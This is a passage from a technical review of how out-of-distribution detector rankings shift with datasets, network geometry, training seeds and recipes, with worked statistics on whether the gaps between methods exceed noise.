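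The weighting of near and far datasets can change which detector ranks first. On CIFAR-100, OE scores 88.30% on the two near sets and 81.41% on the four far sets, while one aggregated version of BBAS scores 79.96% and 88.65%. OE leads by 84.9% to 84.3% if the two groups count equally, but BBAS leads by 85.8% to 83.7% if the six datasets do. Neither weighting is wrong, but OE is the better choice for a user who expects mostly near-OOD inputs, and BBAS for one who expects mostly far-OOD inputs, regardless of the overall average.

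### A comparison from anomaly detection

The OpenOOD results cover four ID datasets, too few for a statistical test of whether one method is generally better than another. *ADBench* (2022), a much larger comparison in anomaly detection, reports 98,436 experiments with 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as healthcare and security. Most of these datasets are tables of measurements, not images. Every algorithm ran with the default settings from its original paper, so none gained from extra tuning. Each dataset was split into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

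*ADBench* compares the algorithms using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. The test takes the difference between two algorithms' scores on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether one algorithm has more of the large wins than expected by chance. The correction requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, because more of them would otherwise look significant by chance.

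None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms, which train without labelled anomalies, was statistically better than the rest. Their order varied so much between datasets that 57 datasets were not enough to establish an overall winner, though this does not prove that the algorithms are equally good. Clear winners appeared when the experimenters controlled the type of anomaly. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, was best at finding points that are unusual only for their own neighbourhood. A nearest-neighbour distance, the same idea as KNN in image benchmarks, was best at finding points far from all the normal data.

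Having labels also made more difference than the choice of unsupervised algorithm. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. OE's advantage on near-OOD data similarly comes from seeing examples of what to reject. The comparison is limited because tabular anomaly detectors have no underlying image classifier and *ADBench* does not test the OpenOOD methods. Still, rankings are also unstable outside CIFAR and ImageNet.

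## Why the best method changes with the data and the model

*ADBench* reports clear winners once the type of anomaly is controlled, so anomaly type explains part of the instability in rankings. For image detectors, Tajwar and colleagues examined whether the pair of datasets and the amount of training data also contribute. They trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They then tested each classifier against up to six other datasets, including celebrity faces and scenes. After leaving out pairs that shared many classes, they had 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

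The comparison covers MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and the paper's own method, pairwise OOD detection (POD). For each class, POD averages the squared distances between a new image's features and those of 20 training images. Its score is the smallest of these averages. All four methods ran with fixed settings and without any OOD images for tuning. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one method had a higher AUROC than another.

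| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| POD beats MSP | 13 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 |

No method beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis looks like the best choice with all the training data, but ODIN beats it on 13 pairs with a tenth of the data.

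Win counts can mislead because they leave out the size of each win. In the low-data results, ODIN wins 13 of the 16 pairs, but its average AUROC is 77.8%, almost the same as Mahalanobis's 77.6%. Six of ODIN's wins, all with SVHN as the ID dataset, are by about one point. When SVHN is the OOD dataset, Mahalanobis wins by 34 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and by 30 points with CIFAR-100. A user of a CIFAR classifier who expected inputs as different from the training images as SVHN's house numbers would still do far better with Mahalanobis.

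### The covariance estimate

Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to the covariance matrix Σ, which is hard to estimate from few images. The last feature vector of a standard ResNet-34 has 512 numbers, so Σ has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images. The score uses the inverse of Σ, so errors do most harm in directions where the features vary little. If the true variance along such a direction is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, every squared deviation along it counts twice as much as it should.

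The experiment does not isolate the effect of estimating the covariance from fewer images, because the smaller training set also produced worse classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so every detector had poorer features. POD needs no covariance matrix, yet its wins over ODIN also fell, from 12 to 3, so something other than the covariance must have hurt the distance-based methods. POD's wins over Mahalanobis rose from 4 to 10, as expected if a poorer covariance estimate hurt Mahalanobis. A cleaner test would keep the fully trained network and estimate the covariance from a tenth of the images.

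### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two datasets of points in the plane to show that such reversals do not come from implementation details. In both datasets, a linear classifier provides the MSP score, and the distance-based method uses the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly.

The first dataset has two ID classes, clustered around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and OOD points clustered around (6.5, 6.5). Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear classifier that splits the two classes evenly has its boundary through (−6, −6), at right angles to the line through the clusters. With two classes, the top softmax probability depends only on the distance t from the boundary:

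p = 1 / [1 + exp(−a·t)]

The positive constant a comes from the classifier's weights. The centres of both ID classes are 5.7 units from the boundary, and the centre of the OOD cluster is 17.7 units away, on the same side as the second class. If a is 1, the classifier gives a typical ID point a probability of 99.65% and a typical OOD point 99.999998%. MSP therefore rates every OOD point as more familiar than every ID point, and its AUROC is 0%. The boundary separates the two classes but doesn't show where either class ends. The distance-based method scores 100% because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest class, while each ID test point has training points close by.

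In the second dataset, one ID class is a ring of 15 points with radius 2.5 around (8, 8). The other has nine points on a ring of the same radius around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The ten OOD points lie around the origin, between the two classes. They are closer to the decision boundary than any ID point, so the classifier is least confident about them and MSP scores 100%.

The nearest-neighbour distance scores 32.5%, worse than chance. The origin is about 1.1 units from the centre of the outliers, some of which are in the training set. Neighbouring points on the nine-point ring are 1.7 units apart, and the gap is larger when a neighbour is in the test half of the data. Many ordinary ID points are therefore farther from their nearest training point than the OOD points are.

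That failure comes more from the nearest-neighbour rule than from using distance. When Tajwar and colleagues replaced the rule with POD's, which averages the distances within each class before choosing the closest class, the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%. The outliers are a minority of their class, so they have less influence on an average. Averaging across the two classes as well, instead of choosing the closer one, lowered the AUROC to 0%, because a point midway between the classes has a smaller average distance than a point inside one of them. Three reasonable ways to turn distances into a score therefore gave AUROCs ranging from 0% to 100% on the same 40 points.

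The toy examples prove that neither MSP nor nearest-neighbour distance is better for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, because each method beats the other in at least one example. They do not show how often the features of a trained network resemble either arrangement. In the experiments on images with full training data, the largest gap between MSP and Mahalanobis was 7.4 points, compared with 100 points in the first toy example. The toy examples also do not include Mahalanobis distance, so they cannot explain why it does better in some cases and worse in others.

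Detection also depends on how training arranges the features. Tajwar and colleagues trained another convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs. Its accuracy kept rising, but its detection of SVHN images appeared to get worse after 200 epochs. The decline is uncertain because the AUROC varied much more between runs than the accuracy did. If the decline is real, training longer on the same images made the features better for classification but worse for detection.

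### Neural collapse

Late in training, the features of a classifier often settle into a simple pattern, which Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. The features of each class gather around their class mean. The class means also spread out evenly around the overall mean μ, so that they are all equally far from it and the angle between any two of them is as large as possible. For C classes, this means that

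cos(μ_c − μ, μ_k − μ) = −1/(C − 1)

for any two different classes c and k. With three classes the angle is 120°, and with ten it is about 96°. In addition, the last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean, a property known as self-duality. The classifier then behaves as if it simply chose the class with the nearest mean.

Real networks only approach this state, and how close they get matters for a detector. Class typical matching (CTM) scores an image by the cosine similarity between its feature vector and the closest class weight vector. In a fully collapsed network, ID features line up with the weight vectors of their classes, so the cosine is close to 1, while an OOD feature that falls between the classes has a lower value. If the weights and the class means point in different directions, even a typical ID image has a low cosine, and CTM loses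 much of its advantage.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether this geometry explains changes in detector rankings in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised 2026). They compared 20 detection scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet, using 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and 40 vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The VGG-13 networks were trained in three ways. One uses ordinary cross-entropy with an added confidence estimate, and the other two change the loss so that the network learns when to doubt its answer or abstain.

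The OOD images come from datasets such as SVHN, Places365 and Textures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured each dataset's distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, an image–text model, and clustered the datasets into near, mid and far groups instead of using the usual near and far ones. They scored detectors by the area under a risk–coverage curve, which shows how many failures remain as a system accepts more inputs in order of confidence, so a lower area is better. For each setting, they report a group of leading detectors that rank tests could not separate.

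| Shift | VGG-13 trained from scratch | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit, often NNGuide | No single family |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

On the convolutional networks, the leading scores change from those based on logits to those based on the geometry of the features as the shift grows. fDBD averages the distances from a feature vector to the decision boundaries and divides the result by the vector's distance from the mean of the training features. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to confident training images. On the transformers, most of the leading scores measure how far a feature vector lies outside the subspace that the training features occupy. The residual score is the part of ViM that measures this distance, used alone, and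 kernel PCA allows the subspace to be curved. The exception is pNML, which measures how easily refitting the last layer to the test image could change the prediction.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change of winners on convolutional networks to the length of the feature vector. Apart from the constant added to each logit, doubling the vector's length doubles the logits. A far-OOD image with an unusually long vector can therefore have high logits even if the vector points in no class's direction. CTM is unaffected because a cosine does not depend on length. They infer this mainly from the change of winners, so the explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

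The transformers are much less collapsed than the convolutional networks. The study's measure of self-duality is 0 when the weights and class means match perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it averages 0.03 for VGG-13 and 1.27 for the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning leaves many directions from pretraining in place, and that some of these respond to OOD images. However, only the transformers were pretrained, so the comparison cannot show whether the same detectors would work best on a transformer trained from scratch.

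### From geometry to a choice of detector

To measure the link between geometry and rankings, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each network with eight numbers that measure how tightly each class clusters, how evenly the class means and weight vectors are spaced, and how well the means and weight vectors agree. For every pair of model configurations, they calculated how much these numbers differed and how much the detector rankings differed. The correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.59 for the transformers. When they shuffled the configurations 9,999 times, correlations this high were rare (p ≤ 0.004 in every case).

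The correlation does not show that geometry causes the rankings. The most predictive of the eight numbers measures how far the angles between weight vectors are from their ideal value. For VGG-13, it is 0.25 with 10 classes, 0.14 with 20, and 0.07 with both 100 and 200. It varies mostly with the number of classes, and ID datasets with different numbers of classes also differ in many other ways. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect which dataset the network learned rather than how far its features had collapsed.

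Stronger evidence comes from changing the features of a fixed network, which can reorder the detectors even when the test images stay the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used principal component analysis to keep only the main directions of the training features, then recalculated the scores. On the convolutional networks, using a single set of directions for all classes improved Mahalanobis in 50 of 64 comparisons and also helped CTM, but using separate directions for each predicted class made CTM significantly worse. On the transformers, the class-specific version put GradNorm, a gradient-based score, in the leading group in four settings instead of one.

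A user choosing a detector needs to predict which ones will perform well. *MetaOOD* (2024), a method for choosing detectors automatically, describes most existing selection methods as trial and error or rules of thumb, such as taking a popular detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead trained a separate logistic regression for each detector to predict whether it would be in the leading group, using the eight geometric numbers, the ID dataset and the type of shift (near, mid or far). They shortlisted any detector with a predicted probability above 50%.

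The regressions were fitted on VGG-13 and applied unchanged to 56 ResNet-18 networks. The measure of success was regret, which is how much worse the best shortlisted detector performed than the best detector overall. The best fixed choice was to use CTM every time.

| Shift | Regret of the shortlist | Regret of always using CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Mid | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
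| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

The predictions used no OOD images from the ResNet-18 tests, although the VGG-13 results used for training came from full OOD evaluations. The reductions of 51% to 84% also overstate the predictor's performance. A shortlist has between 4.2 and 6.5 detectors on average, and its regret depends on the best of them, which a user without OOD images could not identify. A shortlist of all 20 detectors would have a regret of zero. Comparing the predicted shortlist with a fixed one of the same length would be fairer than comparing it with CTM alone.

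The predictor also requires information that a user may not have, such as whether the future shift will be near, mid or far. It needs several networks of the same architecture, because it expresses each geometric number relative to the average for that architecture. None of the baselines uses the ID dataset or the type of shift, so part of the gain could come from those two inputs. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the ID dataset from the inputs, regret rose only slightly, to 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40. But the geometric numbers contain some information about the number of classes, so this result does not show how much the collapse contributes.

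The test covers only one transfer, between two convolutional networks, with a single ResNet-18 for each combination of settings. Both architectures used the same ID datasets, so the test does not show how the predictor would perform on a new set of classes. It also doesn't include ImageNet or a transfer to a transformer, where the geometry differs most. When the choice was limited to detectors based on logits and probabilities, the predictor did worse on far-OOD images than a fixed detector, with a regret of 4.99 compared with 3.77 for the fixed detector. The study supports the idea that a trained network contains useful information about which detector will suit it, but it does not yet provide a reliable selection tool.

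### How normalisation rescues the Mahalanobis distance

Results for the Mahalanobis distance show more directly how a network's features can decide a method's rank. Müller and Hein tested it on two ImageNet classifiers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. On SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy, the method accepted 58.2% of the OOD images in NINCO at the usual threshold. On a less accurate ViT-B/16 (84.5%), it accepted only 31.3%. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the plain Mahalanobis distance ranked first of 16 methods on the ViT and 13th on SwinV2-B.

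The difference comes from the uneven feature lengths that Mahalanobis++ corrects. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would be almost constant, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose variations largely cancel out. For a vector of 1,024 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length varies by roughly 2%. The lengths vary far more in SwinV2-B, whose feature vectors also have 1,024 numbers.

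With lengths this uneven, a shared covariance matrix fits no class well. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction. Their shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A point 3 units from the class mean is three standard deviations away in the compact class but only one in the spread-out class. The Mahalanobis score uses the shared variance, so it gives both points a squared distance of 9/5 = 1.8. The detector can therefore miss an OOD image near the compact class and wrongly flag an ordinary image from the spread-out class.

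Normalisation removes much of this mismatch. Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of individual classes departed from the shared variance. Normalisation reduced this departure from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and left it at 0.05 on the ViT. They also changed the lengths of OOD feature vectors and found that longer vectors were easier to detect and shorter ones harder. This experiment is stronger evidence of a link between length and the failure than a correlation between models would be.

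Normalisation cut the share of NINCO images that SwinV2-B accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same figure as the ViT with the plain distance. Mahalanobis also moved from 13th place to first in the average over five datasets. Across 44 ImageNet models, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three models got worse. One was a ResNet-50, and the other two had the same training recipe as the ViT above, a mix of data augmentation and regularisation that already keeps feature lengths even.

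Müller and Hein describe the improvement on CIFAR-100 as smaller than on ImageNet, but their average improvements are similar. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks falls from 52.5% to 44.1%, so uneven feature lengths are not only a problem of large datasets. On SwinV2-B, one line of code was enough to make Mahalanobis the best method available, but anyone who had tested only the plain distance would have concluded that it does not suit ImageNet transformers. A user can check for uneven feature lengths with ID images alone, by comparing the variation in length with the variation a Gaussian model predicts.

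### Whether a ranking exists

The toy datasets prove that MSP and nearest-neighbour distance have no general ranking, if the ranking has to hold for every conceivable pair of distributions. A method could fail this very demanding standard and still be the best choice for most of the images that a real system receives. Mahalanobis++ comes close to this on ImageNet, where it was the best method on 30 of the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested. The Mahalanobis family was also at or near the top for every classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

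Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue instead that detectors do have a ranking once the model and the type of shift are known. If "type of shift" means one exact distribution of OOD images, this is true by definition, because each detector has a single expected score and the scores can be ranked. The claim is informative only if a rough description such as "near-OOD" is enough to determine the ranking.

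The rough descriptions have been inadequate so far, as the reversal of MSP and centroid–MSP between two near-OOD datasets showed, but finer ones help. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight transformer detectors tied for the lead when they used a single far group. When they split that group into mid and far sets, kernel PCA reconstruction error led on the mid sets, and the residual score and ViM led on the far sets.

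Tajwar and colleagues also argue that the task as usually stated is too broad, and recommend narrower versions in which methods might perform consistently. Their own attempt to narrow it, by letting ODIN and Mahalanobis use OOD samples to choose their settings, had limited success. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data, but on only 6 with a tenth of it.

The evidence better supports the view that the best method depends on the data and the model, but this only partly helps a user choose one. Before deployment, a user can easily measure the model's feature lengths and class means, but usually doesn't have the OOD images the detector will face. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) makes a similar point about detector settings, since performance can vary significantly with the stand-in OOD dataset used to tune them.

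With SwinV2-B, the detector with the best average can do much worse than another on a particular dataset. Mahalanobis++ has the best average FPR@95 over the five OOD datasets, at 26.7%, but on SSB-hard it accepts 62.0% of the OOD images, against 47.8% for energy. On iNaturalist, Mahalanobis++ does better, accepting 1.6% against 13.9% for energy. GEN, the softmax-based score, averages 31.8% and is not the best on any of the five datasets, but it is always within 10 points of the best method. Mahalanobis++ is the better choice for a user who expects a mixture like these five datasets. GEN is safer for a user who doesn't know which of them future inputs will resemble and wants to avoid falling far behind the best method on any.

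## Whether a gap between methods is larger than the noise

In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, MSP beats energy by 0.45 AUROC points on the near-OOD sets. The order might reverse with another sample of test images, a retrained classifier or different datasets. These are separate sources of uncertainty, and reducing one does not reduce the others. A test set of 50,000 images, for example, makes the sampling error tiny but does not show whether the same detector would win after retraining.

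### The sampled test images

FPR@95 is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from a short calculation. Fix the classifier, the detector and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector accepts the i-th OOD image and 0 if it flags it, and let p be the share it would accept in an unlimited supply of similar images. Each Zᵢ then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The measured FPR@95 is the average of n such values, so for independently sampled images

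Var(FPR@95) = p(1 − p)/n

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals one quarter. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which gives

SE ≤ 1/(2√n)

Rozumnyi and colleagues apply this bound to Fi-ImageNet-1k, which has only 655 images. The bound is 1/(2 × 25.6), or 1.95 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points either way. It is 0.65 points for NINCO's 5,879 images and 0.23 points for SSB-hard's 49,000.

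The calculation treats the threshold as known, although it is estimated from a sample of ID images. With the 48,365 ID images in this benchmark, the true share of ID images accepted has a standard error of about 0.1 points. A smaller ID test set would add more uncertainty.

Rozumnyi and colleagues drew samples of 655 images from 14 larger OOD datasets. The standard deviation of FPR@95 between samples from the same dataset, averaged over the datasets, was 1.39 to 1.80 points, depending on the network. The standard deviation between datasets was much larger, at 12.7 to 16.4 points. A sample of 655 images is therefore large enough to show that Fi-ImageNet-1k is unusually hard. On EVA02-L, its best FPR@95 is 16.8 points above that of the next-hardest dataset.

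The spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points describes how much the datasets vary in difficulty, using the best detector for each one, but the gaps between detectors are much smaller. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the two best detectors are at most 2.8 points apart on each of the eight networks, and they tie on EVA02-L.

Whether a gap of 2.8 points exceeds the sampling noise depends on how often the two detectors disagree. Both score the same images, so an image that both accept or both flag does not affect the gap. If they disagree on a share d of the images and their FPR@95 differs by δ, the standard error of the gap is

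SE(gap) = √[(d − δ²)/n]

For a gap of 2.8 points on 655 images, the standard error is 1.2 points if the detectors disagree on 10% of the images and 1.7 points if they disagree on 20%. The gap is more than two standard errors in the first case but less than two in the second. The detectors' published FPR@95 values are not enough to determine how often they disagree.

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, give an example of how much it matters to compare methods on the same images. They drew 100 random sets of 10,000 OOD images and scored them with the same classifier. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, energy averaged 87.76% AUROC and maximum logit 87.73%, each with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Energy scored higher on all 100 draws, even though the gap between the averages was less than a quarter of the standard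 deviation. The two scores put the images in almost the same order, so an easy draw helped both about equally.

Across four pairs of ID and OOD datasets, only KNN and Mahalanobis changed places in the AUROC ranking. They averaged 75.56% and 75.52%, respectively, with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Szyc and colleagues report in their supplement that the corresponding standard deviations of FPR@95 were between 0.20 and 0.47 points, below the bound of 0.5 points for 10,000 images.

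### The random seed

Retraining the classifier had a much larger effect in the same study. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet, mostly the 152-layer version, on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet-v2, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. For each network, the OOD data were SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset. They compared MSP, maximum logit and energy with four feature-based detectors: KNN, Mahalanobis, the local outlier factor (LOF) with Euclidean distance, and LOF with cosine distance.

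They trained each network ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 92.73% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.27 points. The table shows the average and standard deviation of each detector's AUROC on these classifiers, and its best and worst rank among the seven detectors.

| Detector | SVHN as OOD | Highest minus lowest | Ranks | CIFAR-100 as OOD | Highest minus lowest | Ranks |
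|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 3.28 | 1–3 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 1.34 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 4.76 | 1–5 | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 4.77 | 2–6 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 1.29 | 1 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 27.81 | 1–4 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 13.09 | 4–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 23.01 | 4–7 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 21.53 | 4–6 |
| KNN | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 50.02 | 1–7 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 24.13 | 4–7 |
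| LOF, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 22.39 | 6–7 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 9.07 | 4–7 |

With SVHN as the OOD dataset, KNN ranked first with at least one seed and last with at least one other. Its best and worst AUROCs were 50 points apart, and since AUROC can't exceed 100%, the worst run was no better than chance. Depending on the seed, a researcher who trained only one classifier could have concluded that KNN was the best of the seven detectors or that it was useless.

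The order of the methods depended less on the seed in Szyc and colleagues' experiments than they conclude. They say that someone could obtain almost any order by choosing the seed, but with CIFAR-100 as OOD, energy came first, maximum logit second and MSP third in all ten runs. Even with SVHN as OOD, MSP was always in the top three and cosine LOF was always sixth or seventh.

Energy beat maximum logit in all ten runs, by an average of 0.03 points. If the two were equally likely to win each run, one of them would win all ten only about once in 500 experiments, so the order is probably real for these networks. But the lead is far too small to matter to a user. By FPR@95, energy led in eight runs and maximum logit in two.

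The choice of metric matters more with SVHN as the OOD dataset. MSP has the best average AUROC, but Euclidean LOF has the best average FPR@95, accepting 62.3% of the OOD images compared with 74.5% for MSP. This 12.2-point advantage is hard to rely on because LOF's FPR@95 varied by 50 points between seeds.

MobileNet's results also depended on the OOD dataset. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, the top three were again the same in every run, this time with maximum logit ahead of energy. With SVHN as OOD, energy's AUROC varied by 18 points and its rank ranged from first to fifth. A ranking that is stable on one OOD dataset may therefore not be stable on another, even with the same ten networks.

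### Architecture, stopping point, data split and augmentation

CIFAR-10 networks called "ResNet" can differ in design, because the original takes larger images and programmers adapt it in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions with 101 or 110 layers, whose accuracies were 94.50%, 93.64% and 92.91%. On SVHN, the AUROC of maximum logit was 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13%, in the same order. KNN was the best detector on the first two networks, and cosine LOF was the best on the third. Some of these differences may come from the random seed, but the 19-point range for maximum logit across the three networks is four times its range over ten seeds.

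When training stopped had a similar effect when SVHN was the OOD dataset. Szyc and colleagues tested the detectors after every epoch (one pass through the training data). After accuracy had levelled off, the AUROC still fluctuated enough to change the order of the methods. With the other CIFAR dataset as OOD, the fluctuations were smaller and the order did not change. Stopping training at epoch 120 instead of 130 may therefore change the published ranking, even if the detection methods are the same.

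In another experiment, they pooled the official training and test images and re-split them in ten different ways, keeping the original proportions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again steady, at 94.41% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. KNN, Mahalanobis, MSP and cosine LOF each came first at least once when SVHN was the OOD dataset, but energy again came first in all ten runs when CIFAR-100 was.

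Data augmentation, which alters training images to make a classifier more robust, produced the widest differences. The table gives the best detector for each of the six options tried on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution dataset, and the energy detector's AUROC for comparison.

| Augmentation | Accuracy | Best detector | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.64 | LOF, cosine (82.07) | 80.10 |
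| Affine transformations | 94.76 | KNN (92.65) | 91.97 |
| Coarse dropout | 89.27 | Energy (87.74) | 87.74 |
| Colour changes | 87.98 | LOF, cosine (90.45) | 83.98 |
| Crop and pad | 94.01 | Energy (93.45) | 93.45 |
| MixUp | 89.41 | Mahalanobis (89.25) | 29.08 |

When a classifier was trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, the energy score rated most SVHN images as more familiar than in-distribution images. Differences between augmentations are not noise in the same sense as differences between seeds, because augmentation is a deliberate choice that changed accuracy by up to 11 points. Still, a ranking obtained with one training recipe may not apply to a classifier trained with another.

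Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining produces similar class boundaries but a different arrangement of features. A logit-based detector depends mostly on the boundaries, while a feature-based detector has to learn where each class lies. In their CIFAR-10 networks, this meant describing a space of about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class.

The CIFAR-10 seed experiment fits this explanation. Standard deviations were between 0.4 and 1.5 points for the logit-based detectors and between 3.4 and 14.9 points for the others. But the pattern reversed in an experiment that changed the data split for MobileNet and used CIFAR-10 as OOD, where standard deviations were 6.8 to 7.8 points for the logit-based detectors and 1.5 to 3.8 for the feature-based ones. In an experiment on news articles with eight seeds of BERT, a language model, MSP was the least stable detector, and its rank ranged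 from first to last. Feature-based detectors are therefore often less stable, but the proposed explanation cannot fully account for the differences in stability.

### Why OpenOOD found much smaller differences between runs

The gaps that decide benchmark rankings are small by comparison. Szyc and colleagues list the best and second-best methods on eight comparisons from the first release of OpenOOD. The AUROC gaps range from 0.1 points (KNN over ViM on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10) to 2.5 points (the same two methods on the near-OOD sets). That release used a single training run, so if KNN really had a standard deviation of 7 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, none of these gaps would be strong evidence that one method is better than another.

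But Zhang and colleagues found that KNN's performance barely varied across the three training runs of OpenOOD v1.5. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Szyc and colleagues, seed experiment | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network for CIFAR-10 | ResNet, mostly 152 layers | ResNet-18 |
| Accuracy | 92.73% | 95.06% |
| End of training | after 10 epochs without a lower training loss | after 100 epochs, with a steadily falling learning rate |
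| Runs | 10 | 3 |
| OOD results | one dataset at a time | averages over two or four datasets |
| KNN, near-OOD | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 90.64 ± 0.20 |
| KNN, far-OOD | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |

The small number of runs cannot explain the conflict. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 1.3 points, but even the top of that range is far below 7.68.

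Averaging over OOD datasets is not enough to explain the difference either. The far-OOD figure averages four datasets, so a fluctuation on SVHN alone would shrink by a factor of four. KNN's 0.14 points would then correspond to 0.56 points on SVHN, far less than the 14.89 that Szyc and colleagues found.

Differences in the trained networks are a better-supported explanation. The networks in the data-split experiment were more accurate than those in the seed experiment. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, KNN's average AUROC was 82.05% on the data-split networks, compared with 64.27% on the seed networks, and its standard deviation was 4.06, compared with 7.68. This suggests that KNN is weak and unstable on some of the networks in the seed experiment. Accuracy alone does not identify these networks, because KNN reached an AUROC of 86.90% on the architecture variant with 92.91% accuracy.

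The stopping rule may have contributed, because a rule that waits for the training loss to stop falling can end each run at a different epoch, and AUROC on SVHN depended on the epoch. Under the OpenOOD schedule, the learning rate is close to zero by the end, so the last few epochs change the network very little. But the stopping rule would not explain KNN's instability with CIFAR-100 as OOD, where AUROC varied much less between epochs.

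The number of features could also explain the difference, since a ResNet-18 has 512 and the larger network about 2,000. The two studies also differ in training recipe and stopping rule, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect. Training each network at least ten times with each recipe would separate these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some detectors are unstable under the recipe they used. Across the same three CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation was 0.20 points for KNN, 1.85 for ODIN, 2.40 for Mahalanobis and 4.83 for Gram. A user therefore cannot apply the noise measured for one detector to another.

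If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over m training runs, an approximate standard error for the gap between their averages is

SE(gap) = √[(s₁² + s₂²)/m]

On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, KNN leads relative Mahalanobis by 0.84 points with a standard error of 0.20, so the lead probably reflects a real difference for that network and recipe. MSP leads energy by 0.45 points, but the standard error of 0.30 is too large to settle their order, so MSP's fourth place in the CIFAR-10 table is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, energy leads MSP by 0.64 points with a standard error of 0.08, so that lead is fairly secure.

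The formula treats the two methods as if they ran on separate networks. Post-hoc methods share the same networks, so comparing them run by run would be more precise, as energy's consistent wins over maximum logit showed. That comparison requires the result of every run, not just averages and standard deviations. Neither calculation is possible with only one ImageNet-1K network, so ASH's 0.8-point lead over ReAct on the near-OOD sets could be larger or smaller than the effect of retraining.

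Szyc and colleagues recommend that authors report every relevant training detail and give confidence intervals from several runs, though they acknowledge that retraining large models is expensive. Some newer studies do repeat the training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for instance, trained five networks for each combination of architecture and training method.

### Testing a ranking across datasets

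The Friedman test checks whether the differences in a ranking are larger than chance would produce. It needs results for k methods on N blocks, where a block is usually a dataset. Within each block, the test ranks the methods from 1 to k. If the methods were equally good, their ranks would vary from block to block and each method's mean rank R̄ⱼ would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic grows as the mean ranks move away from this value:

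Q = [12N / (k(k + 1))] · (R̄₁² + … + R̄ₖ²) − 3N(k + 1)

For a small number of blocks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recommend converting Q into

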